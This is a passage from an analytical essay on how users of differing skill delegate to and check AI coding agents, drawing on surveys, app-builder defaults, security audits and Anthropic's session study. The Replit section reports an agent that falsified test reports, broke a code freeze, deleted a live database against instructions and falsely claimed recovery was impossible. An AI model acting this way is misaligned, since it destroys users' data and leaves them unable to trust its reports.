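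The table gives each group's median answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I carefully test or review it before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
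| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first three statements. Non-developers differed most in what they do when something breaks. They prompt again more often than professionals do, and they are more likely to give up because they can't understand the code.

People who gave similar answers about testing may behave differently, because "test or review" covers both a professional who reads every line and a shop owner who tries every button. On a separate question, about 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only the non-developer group included people who said they never do. Fawzy and colleagues also found that people who had spent more time coding without AI checked more often. After the researchers accounted for this experience and for use of AI tools, a person's group no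 longer predicted how often they checked.

The survey has two limitations as evidence about non-programmers who use agents. Only 46% of the non-developers said they never code without AI, so many of the rest can probably read some code. And 78% used ChatGPT, while about 6% used Claude and 2% Cursor, so many were probably copying code from a chat window. That gives the AI much less autonomy than letting an agent edit files and run commands.

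*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes one such adult, a teacher with no background in software development who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and had the tool correct the bugs. The study reports that the tool still made significant mistakes but that she ended up with the app she needed. She was better prepared than many beginners, because the app was the last of more than 20 portfolio pieces she made with AI tools during an online Google course. She could write the specification without knowing any code, and it gave her something to check the app against.

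### Why people check by behavior

Someone who can't read code can still judge whether a button works. This is a sensible way to check an app with a visual interface. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that such apps can be hard to build but easy to evaluate by looking. A teacher also knows better than most programmers what a school-trip app should do. For example, a programmer wouldn't learn from reading the code that the school requires two adults on every bus.

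But testing an app by its behavior covers only the situations the tester thinks of. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems each build four web apps and then modify them in stages. They found 23 failures in which the app kept running and looked normal. In all three image galleries, for example, reloading the page could move a user's favorite mark to a different picture. In one shop, a discount code failed only if the cart contained a limited-edition item.

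A patient non-programmer could find both faults without opening a file, by reloading the gallery and trying the discount with different kinds of products. The students' 26 tests of unusual inputs suggest that few people do much of this testing unprompted.

Non-programmers can also ask another AI to look for faults. Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in a set of apps, and the best general-purpose model they tried found 26. Their own tool, which lets users state what should happen on the screen and then analyzes the code for violations, found all 30. But it can check only certain kinds of behavior, and would have fully covered 11 of the 23 failures in the earlier test.

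Asking an agent to write its own tests is less reassuring, because tests aren't independent evidence if AI wrote both them and the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes this point, which is also the objection to StrongDM's factory.

### A sign-up page that exposes every customer

Suppose the pottery studio owner from the first section asks an agent for a sign-up page. Customers enter their name, email address and phone number, and the page saves these in an online database. Because each customer's browser contacts the database directly, the database needs a rule about who may read which record. The rule should compare the record's owner with the person who is logged in:

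`using (auth.uid() = user_id)`

The agent instead writes a rule that is always satisfied:

`using (true)`

The page still requests only the current customer's record, so every customer sees the right details. But anyone who copies the request from the browser and removes the customer's ID from it can download the whole list.

This kind of mistake has happened on real websites. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) cites an official 2025 vulnerability record for sites built with Lovable, an app builder popular with non-programmers. Weak database rules let visitors read users' data without logging in. The researchers also found that faulty access controls in a healthcare provider's app exposed a large amount of customer information.

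The studio owner, a novice and a professional would probably notice different things:

- **The studio owner** signs up, receives a welcome message and sees his own name. If he is careful, he creates a second account and confirms that it doesn't show the first customer's details. Every test passes. In Manual mode, the agent might even show him the faulty rule before saving it, but he wouldn't know what it meant.
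- **A novice** might also try a blank email address or sign up twice. If she opens the page's code, she finds the line that requests only the current customer's record and may conclude that the data is private. A little reading could make her more confident without making the page any safer.
- **A professional** who has built websites knows that visitors can change whatever their browser sends, so she looks for the rule in the database and sees `true`. She could also find the problem without reading any code, by logging out and requesting every record.

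The professional's second method also checks behavior. The studio owner could ask the agent to run the same test, which would probably find the leak. He wouldn't need to be able to read the rule, only to know that a page can look private when its data isn't. A professional in a hurry who only clicks through the page would miss the fault just as he did.

### Do non-programmers accept code unseen?

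Most non-developers in the survey reported testing their apps, as the teacher did, so it is wrong to say that non-programmers accept an agent's work without checking it. They do usually accept code that nobody has read, but often their only alternatives are to pay a programmer or do without the software. A professional who skips reading the code has chosen to, so skipping it is stronger evidence of willingness to delegate among professionals than among non-programmers.

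Some professionals do skip it, including Willison at times, and the programmers that Sarkar and Drosos studied often only scanned the changes. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) suggests that many others would be willing to leave much of the reading to an agent. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked 171 people who use coding agents for software development who should do various tasks:

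| Task | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Decide that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

A developer who follows the most common answers on the last two tasks but leaves the review to an agent is in a position somewhat like the studio owner's, because both decide to release code they may not have read. But the developer is much better able to choose what evidence to ask for.

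These answers describe what respondents think should happen, not what they do. Ververs and colleagues found respondents through LinkedIn and their own contacts, so the sample isn't representative. The survey also doesn't show that professionals have given up reviewing since 2025, because the researchers had studied four prominent early adopters from that year and concluded that they, too, shared reviewing with their agents.

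The two observational studies are from 2025 and largely or entirely predate the more reliable models released that November. Students with a current agent would probably write fewer prompts about broken features. That could give them time for more thorough tests, or they might stop checking sooner because nothing looks wrong. The experiment with planted faults makes less checking seem more likely, since people looked hardest just after a visible failure. Newer agents presumably also make fewer hidden mistakes, so less checking doesn't necessarily mean that more faults get through.

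## App builders for non-programmers and the Replit database deletion

Someone who builds an app with Lovable or Replit faces far fewer approval prompts than most new Claude Code users did before August 2026. Both companies let their agents change code without asking, and both host the finished app and its data. A non-programmer's session can therefore look highly autonomous because of the product's design, regardless of the user's preference. Product design also contributed heavily to the best-known accident involving such a tool, the July 2025 deletion of a live database belonging to the founder and investor Jason Lemkin.

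### What the agents do without asking

Replit started in 2016 as a website where beginners could run code without installing anything. Today its agent handles everything from design to hosting, according to Platformer, and Lovable works in much the same way. The table compares the defaults that Lovable and Replit described in their documentation in the second half of 2026:

| | Lovable | Replit |
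|---|---|---|
| Changing code | No approval | No approval |
| Adding to the live database's structure | No approval | User approves when publishing |
| Deleting or renaming parts of that structure | Agent refuses | User approves when publishing |
| Spending money | Pauses when one message has cost 20 credits | Asks before a paid action starts |
| Where users can see code changes | A "Details" view that replaces the app preview | A "Changes" button in the project's history |
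| Who normally hosts the app and its data | Lovable | Replit |

Lovable's agent can work on a single message for up to ten hours. Users can set each of its database tools to always allow, ask each time or never allow, but all of them default to "always allow", including the tools that change access rules and configure logins. Both products also have a planning mode for people who want to approve a plan first.

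Spending is one of the few things both agents stop to ask about. That makes some sense for people who can't program, since they can judge a price much better than a database command. But it means a pause in one of these sessions may show concern about the bill rather than the agent's actions.

The same product can also require more approval when people use it through another tool. Anthropic offers a plugin that lets Claude users work with Lovable, and the plugin requires confirmation before any command that writes to the database or changes its structure.

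Designers can also give agents less freedom than users want. In the Replit forum post *Go back to unified Database*, ericgurr says he wanted the agent to correct errors in his app's live data but found that it could change only the test copy. He asked how to go back to using one database for both.

Some of the autonomy that non-programmers give agents is therefore the designers' choice, since many users may never have opened the permissions page. The documentation can't show how much, because that depends on how many users would pick the same settings if they had to choose.

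### The July 2025 deletion

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. Fortune (2025) introduced him as a software engineer, but SaaStr presented the project as a test of vibe coding "without a developer". According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university blog, he had asked Replit's agent to build a front end (the screens people would use) for a database of business contacts.

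He was enthusiastic at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his posts from that week. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and reported $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports.

By then Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also written in the project's instruction file that the agent must show every proposed change and get permission before making it. The agent then deleted the live database, which SaaStr says held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

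How the deletion happened is less certain, because much of the story comes from the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent named the command `npm run db:push`. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the one defined in the app's code, and it can delete tables in the process. The agent said it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. If the database was already empty, something else may have emptied it, and the published accounts don't resolve this.

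The agent's confession is poor evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't restore the database and that all earlier versions were gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, so the data was lost only temporarily. The Stack points out that Replit had already explained in its introductory documentation that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin described the project as a demo app, though one with real data in it.

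He started using Replit again on 19 July. The next day he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

### Which safeguards a professional team would have had

The most important cause was that Replit used one database for both testing and the live app. Professional teams normally use separate databases, so that a mistaken command during development destroys only test records. In its account, SaaStr admits some fault because nobody there had imagined that the test and live databases could be the same. But Replit had set it up that way, and some of its customers had no reason to know they should ask whether the databases were separate.

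The freeze failed for a different reason. It was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in Replit's software blocked commands while it was in effect. A professional team would more likely enforce a freeze by blocking releases or withdrawing people's access. That might not have saved the data either, because blocking releases doesn't stop a program that already has the database password. The team would also have needed to keep the password from the agent. Professionals can make Lemkin's mistake too, by writing "never touch the live database" in an agent's instruction file and relying on that to prevent access.

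Lemkin's limited ability to inspect the work probably mattered least to the deletion. The agent deleted the database by running a command, so there was no faulty code for a reviewer to catch before release. A permission prompt would have let him refuse, but he would have needed to recognize `npm run db:push` as dangerous. Many professionals might also have approved it, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands.

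Technical knowledge would have helped more before and after the deletion. An experienced programmer could have run the tests instead of relying on the agent's reports, and would probably have looked for a backup before believing that none existed. Lemkin told Fortune that with what he had since learned, the deletion would still have happened, but he would have challenged the agent's claim about it.

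Ordinary professional practice would therefore probably have protected the database, mainly by keeping databases separate. But that practice doesn't protect everything an agent can reach. Agents used by Anthropic's engineers have deleted branches of shared code. Vanlightly describes a case from around the same time as Lemkin's in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a man who was trying it out. Programmers who keep a company's databases well separated may still run an agent on a laptop with files that exist nowhere else.

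### How Replit changed its product

Within days, Replit had begun to roll out separate test and live databases, and Masad had promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. On 1 August, Replit (2025) also gave the agent access to the company's documentation, which might have prevented the false claim about recovery.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database, though for most apps it can read a copy. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the live data, and applies the changes only after the user approves. Unlike Lemkin's written rule, this protection doesn't depend on the agent understanding its instructions.

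Some of the risk has moved to the approval step at publishing. If the agent renamed a table during development, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename, and a user who doesn't confirm it loses the data in that table. A shop owner who doesn't know what a database table is may well get this wrong. The separation also covers only the database that Replit manages, so the safety of data in another company's database depends on how someone set up that database.

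Lovable protects live data differently. It says its editor and the published app share one database, but the agent won't delete or rename tables and columns unless the user changes a setting. Instead, the agent adds a new column and copies the data over. This restriction would block some of the commands that could have caused Lemkin's loss, but it doesn't cover deleting the records inside a table.

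### Exposed data in Lovable apps

We can't tell from Lemkin's case how often agents delete data, or whether non-programmers lose more of it than professionals do. The case became famous partly because he posted about the project every day to an audience of software founders. Fortune wouldn't have covered a hobbyist's loss of less important data.

Two Replit employees had produced something closer to a rate for a different problem a few months earlier. In March 2025, Matt Palmer and Kody Low tested 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase for the fault in the pottery studio's sign-up page, a database that gives anyone every record. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes the method:

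1. A script opened each app's homepage and recorded the requests that the page sent to outside services.
2. It changed each request to ask for all the data instead of only what the page needed.
3. It noted which services complied.

The script found 303 such weak points in 170 apps, or 10.3% of those tested. The exposed information included names, email addresses, payment details and the secret keys that apps use to pay for other services.

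The true share could be higher, because the script looked only at homepages and never logged in. It could also be lower, because some tables should be public, such as a shop's product list, and Palmer doesn't explain how the script excluded them. Apps in a showcase may be more polished than most. Palmer also worked for a competitor, although an engineer from another company found the same weakness independently. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, reports that the engineer extracted home addresses and personal debts from several sites in 47 minutes.

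Albergotti notes that even seasoned developers can get these access rules wrong. Lovable's own showcase site had the fault, which is how Palmer and Low got their list of apps. So did Linkable, a paid service that a Lovable employee maintained. In May, two months after the first warning, Palmer could still add a record to Linkable's database that marked him as having paid. Inexperience is therefore only part of the explanation. The mistake is easy for anyone to make when every visitor's browser contacts the database directly.

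Lovable denied the problem at first, according to Palmer, and in April released a security scan that checked whether an app had access rules but not whether they worked. The studio owner's rule, `using (true)`, would have passed. After Palmer published his findings in May, Lovable said it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, notes that the company disputes it because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That responsibility is hard to meet for someone who chose the product because it required no technical knowledge. In April, Lovable had also told users that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure".

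Lovable has since changed its defaults. When a user asks for a contact or booking form, the agent now sets the access rules so that visitors can submit the form but can't read anyone's answers. If this works as described, it would protect the studio's customers even if the owner doesn't know the rules exist.

### Measurements from 2026

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, a broader audit, examined 200 apps and found at least one vulnerability in 182 (91%). Faulty access control was the most common kind and affected 64% of the apps. Small apps had about two vulnerabilities each and the largest about 12, but the small ones had nearly four times as many per line of code.

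Palmer tried one attack on homepages, while the audit counted vulnerabilities of every kind, so the audit's 91% doesn't mean that app security has become nine times worse since his scan. The figures also don't show whether apps by non-programmers are less secure than others, because they include no comparison with conventionally written apps and programmers may have built some of the 200.

Apps can also expose data without any fault in the code. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with its customers.

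Red Access found the apps through Google and Bing, according to Index.vn's summary of a Wired report, so the 1.3% leak rate applies only to the apps it found, which excluded private apps and those the search engines had missed. Lovable and Base44 objected that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose.

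These percentages don't show how large a single case can be. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app whose reversed access check blocked logged-in users and let strangers see everything, exposing 18,697 user records. The app's maker might have noticed this particular fault just by logging in.

Red Access's researchers also said that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Masad replied that Replit's users can choose whether their apps are public and change the privacy setting "with a single click". That is easy for someone who knows the setting exists, but an employee who builds a staff schedule for a hospital may assume that only colleagues with the link can open it, and she would see nothing in the app's behavior to suggest otherwise.

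## Expertise and occupation in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

In its June 2026 study of expertise, Anthropic found that, by at least one measure, people who know more about a task hand more of the work to the agent. A typical instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions in Claude Code, compared with about five for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so some of the experts may be unable to read code. The study also doesn't show whether anyone read what the agent wrote.

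### How Anthropic classified the sessions

The study covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the study mostly compares different people rather than the same person on different tasks. In every session, a user typed instructions in the command line, on Claude.ai or in the desktop app. Anthropic excluded scripts that run the agent unattended and sessions in other companies' code editors.

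Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each transcript on several questions, including what kind of work the session involved. Writing, fixing and testing code, along with directing other agents, made up 56% of sessions. The rest involved operating software (17%), planning or exploring (14%), and analyzing data or writing documents (13%).

The model also attributed each planning and execution decision to the user or the agent. Suppose an accountant asks for a program that matches invoices to payments. She specifies that the two must share a reference number and that their dates can differ by up to two days. The agent decides how to treat duplicate payments. It also chooses the programming language, the files to create and the command that runs the program. The accountant has made two of the three planning decisions, or 67%, and none of the three execution decisions. On average, users in the study made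 about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

These shares give every decision equal weight, although the rule for duplicates might affect the accounts far more than the two-day limit. Some decisions are also hard to attribute. If the agent proposes a rule for duplicates and the accountant replies "fine", either of them could count as the one who decided.

Finally, the model rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or vice versa.

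### Why experts get more work per instruction

Experts' instructions produced more text as well as more actions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more text. Novice and expert are four steps apart, so the adjusted gaps are about 41% for actions (1.09⁴ = 1.41) and 63% for text (1.13⁴ = 1.63).

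| Per instruction | Novice | Expert | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5 | 12 | 140% | About 41% |
| Words of output | 600 | 3,200 | 433% | About 63% |

Most of the raw gap is associated with other differences between novices' and experts' sessions. The remaining gap is substantial, and Anthropic found a gap within every kind of work and every band of task value. The adjustment may remove too much, since it excludes some effects of expertise, such as an accountant taking on more valuable work because she knows accounting.

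On the other hand, Anthropic didn't adjust for the size of the codebase. An agent has to open more files to make a change in a 300,000-line project than in a small one, and the people who work on such projects probably often rate as experts. Some of the remaining 41% could therefore come from the size of the codebase rather than the person's expertise.

Experts may ask for more at once. They can also give the agent a way to check whether it has finished. If the accountant adds that the March file should leave exactly 14 invoices unmatched, the agent can run its program, get 17, find the mistake and try again without asking her. If someone only writes "make the totals match", the agent has to guess what counts as a match. It may stop to ask, or quickly produce something the user rejects. Trust may matter too, since people who have used Claude Code more often auto-approve actions more often,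 but a newcomer to the tool can still be an expert at the task.

A small share of sessions involved much more autonomy than the average. About 2% of sessions averaged over 100 actions per instruction, and one in 2,300 averaged over 500. The data exclude unattended runs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Setting one up takes some technical knowledge, so including them would probably widen the gap between people who can program and people who can't.

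A long chain of actions doesn't necessarily mean good work, though. *How Developers Use AI Agents* (2025), an observational study, found that developers who worked with the agent in increments and responded to its output succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole task at once. Agents have improved a lot since then, so handing over a whole task probably works better now.

### How the sessions ended

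Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The rates below leave out sessions with no clear goal, about 8% of the total. The comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, value, month and subject, by users in the same broad type of occupation.

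| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

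The verified success rate of about 30% understates how often experts succeed, because many sessions go well without leaving hard evidence, for example when a user gets a useful explanation and closes the window. The looser measure is a better guide to failure, and it shows that 23% of novices' sessions didn't succeed even partially, compared with 8% or 9% from the intermediate level upwards. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

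"Abandoned" here means only troubled sessions that failed without producing a single line of code. It excludes sessions where the user gave up after the agent had written 500 useless lines. Someone may also close a failed session and succeed in the next one. Still, the higher rate for novices fits the survey in which people without programming training said they sometimes give up because they can't understand the code.

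The work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices', so it was probably harder. Anthropic thinks this difference may account for part of the gap in recovery rates. It isn't obvious why, since harder problems should make recovery less likely. Perhaps "trouble" means something different in difficult work. A failed test is an ordinary step in a large project, while a novice stuck on a routine job may not know what to ask for next.

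### Knowing the task and knowing how to code

In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On the looser measure of success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success, perhaps partly because they are more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for. Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming.

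Occupation is a poor guide to whether someone can code. Scientists are one of the largest groups outside software, and many of them program regularly. Some of the managers may be former engineers. People who choose to use Claude Code are also probably not typical of their professions.

Users also set their own goals, so a lawyer who gets a script that flags missing clauses in contracts and an engineer who replaces a payment system both count as successful, although the engineer's task is much harder. The success rates by occupation don't appear to be adjusted for difficulty, so the five-point gap doesn't show that lawyers would do nearly as well as engineers on the same task.

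The expertise rating separates the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. A senior engineer who asks a first question about the programming language Rust is rated a beginner at Rust. The accountant with the invoices can reject a program that leaves 17 of them unmatched, even if she has never programmed, because she knows the answer should be 14. But she may not notice that the program also saves customers' bank details in a folder that everyone at the company can open. An engineer reading the code could notice this without knowing how many invoices should match.

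Someone like this accountant could therefore have an agent work autonomously for long stretches, in code she can't read, and appear in the study as an expert. Anthropic's main results don't distinguish her from an expert who programs.

### How much of the link is built in

The way the model rated expertise could produce some of these results by itself. If a user asks the agent to run all the tests, the request makes her look more expert and adds at least one action, and passing tests count as hard evidence of success. Another user who wants the same change but doesn't mention tests may get a lower rating, a shorter chain of actions and less evidence of success, even if the agent writes identical code for both.

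Precise directions have a similar effect, because a detailed request often contains more work than a vague one. The model also read the whole transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more competent.

The way success was measured probably doesn't explain the whole link between expertise and success. Partial success doesn't require tests or commits, and novices did worse on that measure too. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same text, so any bias toward rating smooth sessions as competent would affect both ratings.

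Anthropic checked some labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions the model classified as creating or changing code did contain code changes. There is no comparable record for expertise. A stronger model agreed with the labels in most sessions, but it could make the same mistakes as the first model. Anthropic says the transcripts may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

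Code that appears to work in a transcript may also fail in practice. If the pottery studio's owner tried his sign-up page and typed "great, it works", the session could count as a verified success even if the page exposed every customer's details. Anthropic has no data on whether people later used the code, threw it away or found faults in it.

Outsiders can't easily rerun the analysis with a different rating. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real-world AI use, and that the analyses they publish often address the labs' own questions. Anthropic also benefits if people outside software believe they can succeed with its coding agent. The result about expertise less obviously serves the company's interests, since it means people who don't know their subject get much less from the product.

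### Years of experience among Cursor users

Years of work experience don't depend on how well a session went, which makes them a useful alternative to Anthropic's rating. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used them in a 2025 study of the code editor Cursor. (He isn't the Sarkar who studied recordings of vibe coding.) The study covers 86,665 developers at 1,000 organizations, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an account of it in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership.

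Developers with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code 6% more often. The difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. For example, if less experienced developers accept 50% of the agent's code, those with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%.

That difference is small, and accepting code isn't the same as giving an agent autonomy. Experienced developers may accept more because their instructions lead to better code, because they choose tasks that suit the agent, or because they check less. Sarkar's analysis of 77,024 messages gives some support to the first explanation. The same difference in experience was associated with a 1.6-point higher chance of asking for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the result. Senior developers may also be more confident in evaluating and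 managing the agent's changes, according to Plushcap, a website that summarizes Cursor's own post about the study.

Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, which is hard to explain if acceptance mainly reflects programming skill. Designers may have given the agent simpler tasks or judged the result by how it looked on the screen. Some may have accepted code because they couldn't see what was wrong with it. A high acceptance rate can therefore come from good instructions or from users' inability to spot problems.

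The pattern was the opposite with autocompletion, an older kind of AI tool that suggests code as the developer types. Less experienced developers were more likely to accept its suggestions. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that less experienced ones were also more likely to adopt autocompletion and became more productive with it. Autocompletion may help beginners more because they don't have to describe the task. An agent works from instructions, which experienced developers are probably better at writing.

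But experience doesn't always bring larger gains from agents. At Microsoft, junior engineers' output rose more than mid-level engineers' in weeks when they used an agent. Sarkar's results on output combine people at all levels. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that organizations using the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests, in a comparison of 24 organizations with eight others. These organizations didn't undo significantly more changes, but this doesn't show whose code was better.

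Heavy use is also different from skill. In newer figures from Cursor, 86.6% of the most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles of engagement. People who run several agents at once tend to rank as heavy users for that reason alone, whether or not they are skilled.

### How skill affects delegation and checking

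According to the skill explanation, people delegate differently because they can specify and check different things. A skilled user can hand over a large piece of work in one instruction because she can describe the result she wants and recognize a bad one. An unskilled user may work in small steps but leave more of the important decisions to the agent, because he doesn't know they need to be made. For example, strangers could read the details of the studio owner's customers because he didn't know he had to decide who could see them.

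On this account, more skilled users should get more actions per instruction and also make a larger share of the decisions. Anthropic's results fit the first prediction, but the second is less clear. Sessions in which the agent controlled the planning had unusually long chains of actions, so if novices usually left the planning to the agent, you would expect their chains to be long too. Perhaps novices make most of the planning decisions that appear in a transcript, since "add a booking page" counts as one and the model doesn't list decisions that neither side mentions. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the decision shares for each level of expertise.

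The evidence that skill helps people check an agent's work is more direct. In the experiment with planted faults, advanced programmers found more than three times as many as beginners. In open-source projects, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found that peripheral developers, who contribute only occasionally, were more likely than core developers to merge an agent's pull request without running the project's automated checks. A peripheral developer may be an excellent programmer, so the difference could come from knowing the project or feeling responsible for it.

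Better agents may make this kind of skill more important. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming in economics. The agent got rid of almost all the "loud" failures, which anyone can see because the program doesn't run or leaves out some results. But it got rid of only about half of the silent ones, in which the program runs but returns a wrong value. To notice a silent failure, a user has to know roughly what the answer should be or be able to find the mistake in the code.

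But skilled people don't always check their agents' work, and delegating more gives them more to read. At the typical four instructions per session, an expert's agent would produce about 12,800 words and a novice's about 2,400. At 240 words a minute, the expert would need 53 minutes to read everything and the novice ten, and most people read code more slowly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half the work week to read all their agents' output. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The company's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise, which suggests they see deciding what to check as a separate skill.

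Colleagues may have to check work when the person who delegated it doesn't. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 55% of 299 survey respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. This material can include documents as well as code.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found little sign that working with agents makes developers careless. Awan followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects with no visible agent activity. Some of those projects may have used agents that left no trace, which would hide part of any effect the agents had. The developers who worked with agents also tested slightly more and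 wrote much longer descriptions of their changes.

Skill also varies from task to task. When *The AI Era's Lines of Code* asked people for the main value of a coding agent, 31% of the 74 substantive answers named speed on their usual tasks, and 30% named work in unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies. One person wrote, "I can try things that I was scared to try". An experienced engineer may therefore use an agent for the tasks where she has the least experience. Among the professional developers who were observed, the three who didn't necessarily read the agent's code were all working on something unfamiliar.

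Whether an engineer learns an unfamiliar subject while working with an agent seems to depend on how she uses it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations rather than to do the work for them. A developer who hands over an unfamiliar job may finish it without getting better at checking the next one.
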